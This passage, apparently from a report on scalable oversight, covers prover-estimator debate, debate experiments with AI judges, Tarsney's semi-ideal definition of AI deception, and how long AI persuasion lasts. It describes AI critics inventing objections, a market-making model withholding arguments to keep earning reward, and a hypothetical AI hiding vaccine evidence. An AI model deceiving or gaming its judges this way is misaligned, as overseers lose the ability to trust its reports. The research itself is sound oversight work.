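In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the critic an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to be suitably unsure where the flaw is. The persuader is the prover and the critic is the estimator:

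1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It can also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one is false.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
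5. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points, and the estimator loses them, if the prover correctly predicts the direction of an inconsistency. For instance, it might predict that the estimator's probability for a claim is higher than its probabilities for the subclaims imply. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. The number of points at stake increases each round, so an honest prover who finally exposes a false estimate gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

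Suppose the prover claims that none of ten ranges contains a factor, and both sides know that exactly one does, but not which. The estimator can give each range a 90% chance of being free of factors and the whole claim no chance. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The argument fails because the prover can't find an error in the estimator's doubts.

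Such doubts would also defeat many good arguments, unless those arguments are stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the studies on it. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A proof with 100 essential steps has a *ρ* of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the proof is certain to contain an error.

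Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover has a stable argument and can judge every subclaim correctly, its average payoff is at least a certain amount, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover, including a dishonest one with an unstable argument, some estimator can limit the prover's payoff to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not overwhelmingly more if each step has few subclaims. The computation required includes a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The protocol is cautious in that it rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments.

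The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but doesn't give a practical way to build one, because the construction uses the true answers. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular argument. Nobody knows how many real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs often aren't, and that debaters could put the mathematical parts of an argument into a form that a computer can check.

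The theorem also assumes that the person's judgments in the last round are correct. This may matter a great deal if developers use debate for training, since *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more learning errors. An early version of the prover-estimator theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and fixed.

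### What the debate experiments found

Debate is a rebuttal test in which the critic must also defend its own answer. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments on long reading-comprehension questions, with people as debaters and judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. Their judges, who could not see the stories, did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many consultancy errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted.

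In 2024, Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI debaters. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. At 88% accuracy, a judge's choice has a likelihood ratio of about 7.

An easily persuaded judge makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in an earlier study believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for a false answer half the time, such a judge can't be more than 60% accurate, however good the arguments are. A follow-up study by Samuel Arnesen, Michael and a colleague used a better calibrated judge. Debate was still the only procedure in which stronger persuaders made the judge significantly more accurate.

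When the judge can't see the story, debaters can help just by quoting the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks where the judge could see everything, such as mathematics and code. Debate still did better than consultancy, but on these tasks it did not consistently outperform the judge answering alone. So a large part of the earlier gains probably came from giving the judge missing information.

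Later studies examined what a judge and a critic need for debate to work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that more generally capable AI judges performed better in debates about common misconceptions.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (October 2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether a debater's own view affects how well it argues. They asked four AI models 300 moral and controversial questions, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its view when the question was reworded. The models then debated these questions before a weaker AI judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given earlier. But when another AI model compared single arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer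 and more relevant.

This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also suggests a limit, since a debater who sincerely believes a falsehood might not be at that disadvantage. But the questions had no correct answers, so the study could not test whether debate led the judge to the truth. The judge also chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating. If it shared the debaters' moral views, which is plausible for models with similar training, it would have favored their sincere arguments anyway.

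Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, came closest to testing a critic by itself. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. A critic, which was free to agree, said whether the answer was right, and a weaker model judged the answer. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the solver. The critic made no significant difference in the other two.

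In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the survival formula, the critic raised *d* without raising *s*. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. One judge worked through the problem on its own in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the solver, but in at most 31% when it also heard a critic.

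Before relying on a critic, a tester should find out whether it spots errors better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks its objections. Five pairings are too few to be sure of this rule, and the two conditions failed together, so the study can't show which matters more. In the discussion of their forum post on the study, *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers also agreed with a reader that their format isn't adversarial. The study therefore gives little evidence about critics who want to defeat every argument.

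A stronger critic may not help much either. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self play best of n optimization* that adding a critic made AI answers more accurate, but optimising the critic to win added little.

In the October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed results with AI judges. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, so debate can make a weak judge less accurate. Human judges who had read a debate were right more often when they were more confident. Overall, 61% of their verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

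### Rebuttals that sink sound arguments

A good judge can also give up a true belief for good reasons. In a 1969 paper on the definition of knowledge, the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson imagine someone who sees an acquaintance, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. She is a compulsive liar, and John doesn't exist. But if the witness learned only what she had said, they would no longer be justified in believing that Tom was the thief.

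Philosophers call a fact that would remove someone's justification a defeater. The fact that Tom's mother said this is a misleading defeater, because it removes the witness's justification only by making something false seem likely. Lehrer and Paxson hold that the witness does know that Tom took the book. On their definition, a truth defeats someone's knowledge only if the person was justified in believing it false, and the witness had no opinion about what Tom's mother said.

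But a judge who has just heard the mother can't yet tell whether her objection is misleading, and would be unreasonable to ignore it. The judge needs another fact, such as a birth register with no John Grabit in it. The persuader can supply one in the reply.

Replies seem to matter most when critics are dishonest. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases with or without further rounds after the critic's opening statement. But these critics seldom invented objections, so there was little for a reply to correct. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened judge did invent them. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its verdicts stayed more reliable. However, the solver's replies also used capital letters and accusations, not just good reasoning.

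A tester can prevent some misleading rebuttals by checking facts automatically. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, a program marked every quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only the marked quotations. This would stop a critic from inventing quotations, but not from quoting Tom's mother accurately or insisting that a long argument must have a mistake somewhere.

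Such a critic is a problem even for a judge who reasons well. In the third row of the earlier table, the critic defeats half of all sound arguments, and 66% of the arguments it defeats are sound. The tester can find this out only by testing the critic on arguments already known to be sound, with the same reward for winning as in the real test.

### Stopping when nothing more moves the judge

If a test ends after a fixed number of turns, someone gets the last word. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge significantly favored whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. Having both sides write each round at the same time removes this advantage, but another round might still have changed the judge's mind.

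Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a different stopping rule. One AI model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model then writes something to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The models repeat these steps until the prediction settles. The prediction is like a market price, and the second model like a trader who profits by moving it. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models.

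For example, an argument might raise a judge's belief from 50% to 80%. A rebuttal might then lower it to 45%, a reply might raise it to 60%, and two more arguments might move it to 58% and then 59%. A test would record a rejection if it stopped after the rebuttal, but an acceptance if it stopped after the reply. Under Hubinger's rule, the first model should learn to predict about 59% from the start, because the second model could exploit any prediction based on only part of the exchange.

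A settled opinion can still be wrong, because for some people and some questions, a bad argument may be more convincing than any good one, even after they have heard every counterargument. The rule doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem either. If neither model can find the flaw in a long argument, the judge's belief will settle at a level that depends on how likely the judge thinks a hidden flaw is.

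The second model might also save its best arguments for later to keep the prediction unsettled and go on earning rewards. The proposal therefore needs a model that optimizes only for its reward at the current step. A hard question may also take a person longer to settle than any question used in training, in which case nobody has tested the first model's predictions on similar questions.

Without a trained predictor, a tester can simplify the rule and stop when, say, three new objections in a row each move the judge by less than 3 points. But a judge may stop moving because they are tired or stubborn, or because the critic has run out of ideas. Before accepting the result, the tester can plant an obvious error in a similar argument and check whether the critic still finds it and the judge still responds.

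## Testing whether the judgment survives reflection, more information and time

A judge who no longer responds to objections may still change their mind after a few days of reading, or once they have forgotten the details of the argument. A tester can check for this by giving judges more information and time, then asking them again. To interpret their answers, the tester needs some idea of what the judges would have concluded if nobody had tried to persuade them.

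### Semi-ideal conditions

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed a standard of this kind in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). On his definition, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from the ones they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. These conditions hold when people have seen all the relevant publicly available information and have had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

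Overselling a true claim can count as deception. Suppose someone thinks a new flood wall is 60% likely to protect their town, and would settle on 70% after studying the matter. A statement is deceptive if it leaves their belief further from 70% than it was before. Lowering it to 50% is therefore deceptive, while raising it to 75% isn't, because they end up 5 points from their considered view instead of 10. Raising it to 90% is deceptive even though it moves them in the right direction, because they end up 20 points away.

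Tarsney's definition also covers paltering, since a statement can be true and still lead people away from their considered view. We can apply it to AI systems without settling whether they have beliefs or intentions. Berger objects in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that definitions like this one miss what distinguishes strategic deception, in which a system causes a false belief because it wants someone to hold it. That distinction matters for predicting what a system will do next. But a misled judge is equally wrong whether the persuader was scheming or mistaken, so Tarsney's definition is more useful for testing the judgment.

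Philosophers often appeal to what people would believe with complete information and perfect reasoning. Tarsney avoids this standard because nobody can put a person in that position to find out what they would believe. Whoever applied the standard would have to decide which beliefs are rational, and might then approve of an AI system that hid evidence of a vaccine's side effects to keep people confident in vaccines. Semi-ideal conditions are much less demanding, because people need to have seen the public record but don't have to understand it or reason well about it. A tester can put people in roughly these conditions and ask what they think.

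### The three-way comparison

Tarsney suggests comparing people's beliefs at the start, their beliefs after an AI system's statement, and the beliefs they endorse after the closest approximation to semi-ideal conditions that the tester can manage. If the same people go through all three stages, the statement may influence what they read and how they interpret it. A tester can avoid this by assigning people at random to four groups. In this invented example, the figures are average beliefs in a claim:

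| Group | Average belief |
|---|---|
| No statement and no inquiry | 50% |
| Statement only | 75% |
| Inquiry only | 30% |
| Statement, then inquiry | 48% |

The statement is deceptive because, without inquiry, it moved people from 20 points above the considered view to 45 points above it, an increase of 25 points. The last group, who heard the statement and then studied the question, still ended up 18 points higher than people who studied it without hearing the statement, so inquiry removed less than a third of the effect.

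Tarsney thinks such evaluations are "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He expects that judging a system in general would take thousands of hours per model, because a tester would need many people and a wide range of questions. If 40 people each spend two hours per question on 50 questions, the inquiry alone takes 4,000 hours. Companies can also cheaply produce many variants of a model, and each one might mislead people differently.

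Testers can reuse some of this work. The inquiry-only group never hears from the AI system, so testers can compare its conclusions with the effects of any number of models and repeat only the groups that hear a statement. But the public record changes, so the considered judgments will eventually go out of date.

### Objections to the standard

People's conclusions may depend on the order and form in which they receive information, and the definition specifies neither. Nobody can read everything relevant on the internet, so someone has to choose what to include, and that person has some of the power of the prosecutor who designs the investigation.

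The form in which people get information can affect how much their beliefs change. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report experiments run days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who held a conspiracy theory about the event read a list of the known facts, talked to an AI that argued against the theory, or talked to an AI about something else. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the argument lowered belief by about 7 points in each experiment and the list by only about 1. The AI was trying to persuade people, so its larger effect doesn't mean it brought them closer to their considered view. But a tester who used only the list to approximate that view might have got a different answer from one who let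 people ask questions.

The best reply is to vary the order and form of the evidence at random and see how much the conclusions differ. Suppose people settle on 60% if they read the favorable evidence first and 45% if they read it last. A statement that moves belief from 50% to 80% takes people further from both figures, so it is deceptive by either standard. A statement that moves belief from 50% to 56% takes them closer to one figure and further from the other, so the tester should report that the result is unclear.

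Reflection can also entrench a mistake. He and colleagues found that language models' reasoning tended to reinforce whatever they first believed, and Tarsney's conditions don't require people to do any better. One check is to have people with opposite starting views study the same material. If groups that began at 30% and 70% finish at 52% and 58%, the material has probably had more influence than their first impressions, though both groups could still share a mistake. If they finish at 20% and 80%, there is no single considered view to compare the statement with.

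The hardest case is when the public record supports the wrong answer. Until the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found evidence that a bacterium caused many of them. If Marshall had described the results to a colleague before they were published, he would have moved the colleague away from what the public record supported, so the definition would have classed a true and important statement as deceptive.

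Publishing the results would solve the problem in this case, because they would then be part of the available information. But Tarsney meant his standard to protect people's own judgment, not to guarantee the truth. A tester who is interested in the truth should treat considered judgments as fallible too, and measure how often they are right on questions with known answers.

Tarsney expects the truth to have an advantage when people have more information and time to reflect. Showing people the evidence and giving them time may be enough to lead them toward their considered view, whereas misleading them may depend on their not coming across certain information. If that is right, false beliefs should fade faster than true ones as people learn more.

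### How long persuasion lasts

How long a belief lasts is a separate measure from whether it survives inquiry. A judge may keep a belief for months without learning anything new about it, or abandon it after an hour of research. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure neither. According to *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026), researchers usually treat persuasion as a short-term change between two surveys.

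An early exception was *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the first study, about 760 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes either arguing against the theory or discussing a neutral topic with them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral conversation did. This difference of 1.15 standard deviations is very large for such a short conversation.

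The researchers asked participants for their ratings again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change from the ratings given immediately after the conversation. The average change by two months was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval about −2.2 to 2.3), so a rebound of more than a few points is unlikely.

Later experiments on political opinions found much more decay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for positions on 707 British political issues, and contacted some participants again after a month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, and followed up more than a month later.

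The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued with people about British policies. Between 5 and 10 months later, 2,782 of those people rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

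In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a shorter delay. They paid people to discuss social media with a favorable or balanced chatbot, and asked for their views again three weeks later.

| Experiment | Delay | Immediate effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
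| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, candidate preference | Over 1 month | 34% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

The experiments differ in their topics, participants and methods, so they don't show that the conspiracy beliefs remained weaker because the AI's claims were true. Political opinions are also exposed to months of news and campaigning, while few people may hear anything further about the conspiracy theory they discussed.

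Repetition might make persuasion last. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their views by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. However, the chatbot never mentioned the policy to 40% of these people, so the experiment is better evidence of how rarely the subject arises than of the effect of hearing an argument many times.

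### Why persistence alone proves little

False beliefs can last for centuries, as stories about the Illuminati have. A belief may persist because it is true, but also because it is memorable, because the believer's friends share it, or because nothing ever contradicts it.

False information can keep affecting people after they accept a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still relied on the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire. Offering another cause, such as arson, reduced the effect.

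Asking only "Do you believe the claim?" can miss this. In the 2026 conspiracy trial, an immediate correction reduced belief to below its starting level, but Costello and colleagues measured belief by asking people directly, minutes later. A more demanding test would come some weeks later and use questions that the false claim would help to answer, such as what caused the smoke, without mentioning the claim.

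### Comparing the decay of true and false beliefs

A belief's persistence, like its survival of a rebuttal, is evidence of truth only if true beliefs persist more often than false ones. Suppose a persuader convinces judges of 70% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.17. The invented retention rates below give the share of convinced judges who still accept the claim two months later.

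| True beliefs retained | False beliefs retained | Still accept true claims | Still accept false claims | Likelihood ratio | 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 42% | 12% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 60% | 60% | 42% | 36% | 1.17 | 54% |
| 60% | 80% | 42% | 48% | 0.88 | 47% |
| 10% | 2% | 7% | 1.2% | 5.8 | 85% |

True beliefs last equally well in the first three rows, but a lasting belief is stronger evidence of truth when fewer false beliefs last. In the last row, hardly anyone stays convinced, whether the belief is true or false, yet a belief that does last is the strongest evidence in the table. A tester who looked only at how well true beliefs lasted would rank the persuader in that row worst.

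The tester also needs a comparison group that heard no argument, because judges may drift back to what they thought before. If most of them were right to begin with, forgetting a false argument will make them more accurate and forgetting a true one will not. Reflection would then seem to have exposed the false beliefs, when the judges had only forgotten both arguments. Using questions that people get right about half the time reduces this problem.

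None of the follow-ups above made the comparison. Costello, Pennycook and Rand only argued people out of conspiracy theories, and the political experiments concerned questions with no agreed right answer. The 2026 conspiracy trial did persuade people of falsehoods, but leaving them misled for two months would have been hard to justify. A tester could instead use harmless false claims, such as wrong answers to physics puzzles, and correct them after the last follow-up.

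Some evidence suggests that different beliefs can decay at different rates. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a model that favored either moral rules or good consequences. By the follow-up, the shift toward rules had shrunk significantly, while the shift toward consequences had not shrunk significantly. But a significant decline in one group and a non-significant decline in another doesn't establish that the rates differ. The declines were close in size, and each group had only about 60 people. A tester should compare the rates directly.

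Comparing how much of the persuasive effect lasts for true and false claims takes a lot of people, because the effects have already shrunk by the time of the follow-up. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the immediate effect. Comparing two such percentages, one for true claims and one for false, would be even less precise.

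Their existing data could offer an easier first test. They checked the facts in many of the conversations and found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with immediate persuasion as accurate ones. If views formed in inaccurate conversations faded faster, that would suggest that accuracy helps persuasion last, but it wouldn't prove it, since nobody assigned the inaccuracies at random.

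### Choosing the delay and the sources

The delay should match how long people will rely on the judgment. Whether a belief lasts two months hardly matters for a juror who votes this afternoon, but it does for someone who hears an argument two months before an election. A very long delay can make the test useless, because if nearly all persuasion has worn off, there is little left to compare. Two follow-ups, perhaps at 10 days and two months, show whether beliefs are still changing. People may repeat an earlier rating because they remember giving it, so the tester can wait until the follow-up to ask some participants for their first rating.

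Simply asking judges again after a delay tests what they remember and whatever they happen to come across in the meantime. To test the effect of more information, the tester can either supply sources or let judges search for them. Supplying them gives every judge the same evidence, but the result depends on who chose the sources. Searching is closer to what people ordinarily do, but some judges will look only for evidence that supports their view, and some will ask an AI model, possibly the one that persuaded them. Assigning half the judges to each method would show whether the method affects the result. Those who search should keep a record of what they read.

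### Handling dropouts

Some participants never return, and they may differ from those who do. Costello, Pennycook and Rand lost 14% of their participants. When they assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, the estimated effect fell from 16.8 points to 12.7. Lin and colleagues made the same assumption about the 16% they lost, and the share of the effect that remained fell from 34% to 25%.

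Counting dropouts as unconvinced is cautious when testing whether persuasion lasts at all, but it can be badly misleading when testing whether false beliefs fade faster than true ones. Suppose 60% of returning judges remain convinced on both sides, but 10% of the judges drop out on the true side and 30% on the false side. Counting dropouts as unconvinced gives retention rates of 54% for the true side and 42% for the false side, a gap that comes entirely from the different dropout rates. Counting the false side's dropouts as still convinced raises its rate to 72%. The tester should report the results of both methods, and conclude that false beliefs fade faster only if both support it.

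Researchers can also give extra weight to returning participants who resemble the dropouts. If only half the participants of a certain kind return, each one who returns counts twice. Costello, Rabb and colleagues used this method to test whether conversations about the first assassination attempt on Trump had affected beliefs about a second attempt two months later. People who had talked to the debunking AI were still less likely to think that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden. But the follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later mass shooting, so it is unclear how far such effects extend to new events.

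Researchers sometimes get more precise estimates by looking at individuals instead of groups. Lin and colleagues got the 34% figure by estimating how much of each person's immediate change remained at the follow-up. In their simulations, this method detected a lasting effect 85% of the time, compared with 41% for comparing the randomly assigned groups. In the real data, the group comparison gave a similar estimate, 26%, but it wasn't significantly different from zero.

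Nobody randomly assigned how much each person changed, so something else might have affected both the rating after the conversation and the one a month later. Costello, Rabb and colleagues think this unlikely when the first two ratings are only minutes apart, but they still treat such results as only suggestive. Comparing true and false claims is harder still, because people who fall for a falsehood may change their minds more readily than those who accept a truth. The randomised comparison avoids this problem but needs more participants.

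### Predicting considered judgments from quick ones

If a model could predict what people would conclude after long study, a tester would need far fewer hours of inquiry. Tarsney cites 2018 work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who explored training a model on a few slow, careful judgments and a larger number of quick ones. One of their tasks was checking political claims. In the earlier example, 2,000 considered judgments took 4,000 hours. Collecting 100 of them, along with 2,000 one-minute judgments, would take about 233 hours.

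Tarsney hopes to use considered judgments to train defensive systems, AI systems that add context to other systems' misleading statements. Developers would reward a defensive system when its comments led people to the beliefs that others had reached through sustained inquiry. Collecting the judgments would still be expensive, but developers would need to do it only once for each generation of AI.

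In 2021, Evans and other colleagues suggested a simpler test, in which people ask the AI system itself whether a day of independent research would change their mind. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not a reliable safeguard. People who see an advertisement can't question it, and a capable system might discourage the right questions or answer them misleadingly.

Before relying on such a prediction, the tester should hold back some of the slow judgments and check the model against them. The model should do better than assuming that people will keep their first opinion, which may be hard to beat on questions where study rarely changes anyone's mind. The check should also include persuaders that are new to the model. A model trained only on the political experiments would have wrongly predicted that much of the change in conspiracy beliefs would fade.

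## Testing the argument on judges with different priors and expertise

An argument can survive rebuttal, reflection and time because all the judges share a blind spot. A tester can look for one by giving the argument to judges who start with different beliefs, or who know more about the subject, and comparing how much each judge's beliefs change.

### What should stay constant

Suppose three judges agree that an argument has a likelihood ratio of 4, but begin with different priors.

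| Prior | Posterior | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | +21 | +1.39 |
| 50% | 80% | +30 | +1.39 |
| 90% | 97% | +7 | +1.39 |

Measured in percentage points, the judge who began at 90% seems to have resisted the argument, though all three gave it the same weight. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, removes this illusion because it turns Bayes' rule into addition:

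log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(*a*/*b*)

The tester asks each judge for a probability before and after the argument, converts both to log-odds and subtracts the first from the second. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues planned their comparisons of people's beliefs this way in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the tester should decide in advance how to treat them, perhaps as 1% and 99%. Careless answers also matter more near the ends of the scale, because moving from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds by 0.70, while moving from 50% to 51% changes them by only 0.04.

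Real judges won't all update by the same amount, even if the argument is sound. *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) found that people gave too little weight to both their priors and new evidence. A tester can allow for this by also giving the judges evidence of known strength, such as a medical test result with stated error rates. Judges who have already heard the argument shouldn't update at all, because their priors include it.

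If an argument shifts judges by different amounts, its force depends on something they bring to it, such as knowledge, trust or loyalty, and the tester then has to find out which. An argument that shifts all judges equally may still be unsound, since an invented statistic could move everyone by 1.39.

### Persuading some people and convincing everyone

The idea of testing an argument on different audiences has a philosophical source in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. They called an argument persuasive if it is presented as valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if it is presented as able to win the agreement of every reasonable being, which they called the universal audience. An appeal to local pride may persuade a town council to build a bridge, but it gives an outsider no reason to think the bridge is worth building.

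Speakers have to imagine the universal audience because nobody can assemble it, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca accepted that people in different times and cultures imagine it differently. A varied panel of judges is a rough substitute, though its members may still share a mistake.

The arguments that persuade a particular person can be quite different from those that ought to convince everyone. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to succeed, while those that used logic and evidence were slightly less likely to. The strategies weren't randomly assigned, so the result doesn't show that using logic makes a reply less persuasive.

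### When shared evidence brings judges together

If two judges begin at 10% and 90% and weigh all the evidence alike, the difference between their log-odds never changes, but their probabilities still converge. After five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the first judge is 99.1% sure and the second is 99.99% sure.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two judges' predictions about the future eventually agree if neither judge rules out anything the other considers possible and both see the same endless stream of evidence. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge between them.

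A persuasion trial usually provides only one argument, which can widen the gap between judges' beliefs. A likelihood ratio of 4 moves judges who start at 1% and 10% confidence in a claim to 4% and 31%, which increases the difference from 9 points to 27. But the argument can't move them in opposite directions as long as they agree on how probable the evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) note in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*.

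Judges who disagree about the source may not agree on that. Suppose an engineer who works for a bridge's builder testifies that the bridge is safe. Two judges both think there is a 50% chance that it is, and they agree on how engineers behave:

| | Testifies that a safe bridge is safe | Testifies that an unsafe bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest engineer | 90% | 10% |
| Engineer who covers up faults | 50% | 90% |

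Two judges can reason correctly from the same testimony and update in opposite directions. One is 90% sure that the engineer is honest, so the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 0.86/0.18, or 4.8, and raises the probability that the bridge is safe to 83%. The other thinks there is only a 20% chance that the engineer is honest, so the ratio is 0.58/0.74, or 0.78, and the probability falls to 44%.

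Freeborn and colleagues suggest that linked beliefs like these help explain how Americans responded in 2018 when Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony to the US Senate. Before the hearing, 32% of Americans believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Days later, 45% believed Ford, 33% believed Kavanaugh and 22% were unsure. By then 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. These polls can't show how any individual reasoned, and party loyalty alone could have produced the same split.

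When an argument divides judges, the tester should ask how much each judge trusts the persuader. The tester can also hide the persuader's identity, or replace the persuader's testimony with something the judges can check.

### What people expect evidence to do to others

A rational judge can't predict which way evidence will move their own belief. But Kartik and colleagues proved that when two people disagree, each expects evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior on average, and expects more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

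Suppose Anne thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and Bob thinks it is 80% likely. Both will see the result of a test that is equally accurate for true and false claims.

| Accuracy of the test | Bob's average belief afterwards, as Anne expects it |
|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 80% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 100% | 20% |

With an 80% accurate test, a positive result would raise Bob's credence from 80% to 94%, and a negative one would lower it to 50%. Bob thinks a positive result is 68% likely, so he expects his credence to stay at 80% on average. Anne thinks it is only 32% likely, so she expects Bob's to fall to 64%. Bob likewise expects Anne's to rise from 20% to 36%. An honest persuader may therefore be sure that the evidence will win over sceptics, but only because of its own prior.

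In experiments by Agranov and Detkova, participants predicted how new information would change the beliefs of someone who disagreed with them. They expected it to bring the other person closer to their own view, but hardly expected accurate information to do so more than inaccurate information. They predicted others' beliefs well overall, but made their largest errors when the two people held extreme and opposite views, because they overestimated how far the other person would move. A tester who wants to know how committed sceptics will respond to an argument should therefore ask some of them instead of relying on a prediction.

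Kartik and colleagues also proved that both people expect evidence to shrink the gap between their probabilities on average. The tester can therefore check whether the gap between two groups widens on average over many arguments. If it does, and the share of claims that are true lies between the groups' priors, the groups must be interpreting the evidence differently or misjudging its weight.

### Debates before judges with mistaken beliefs

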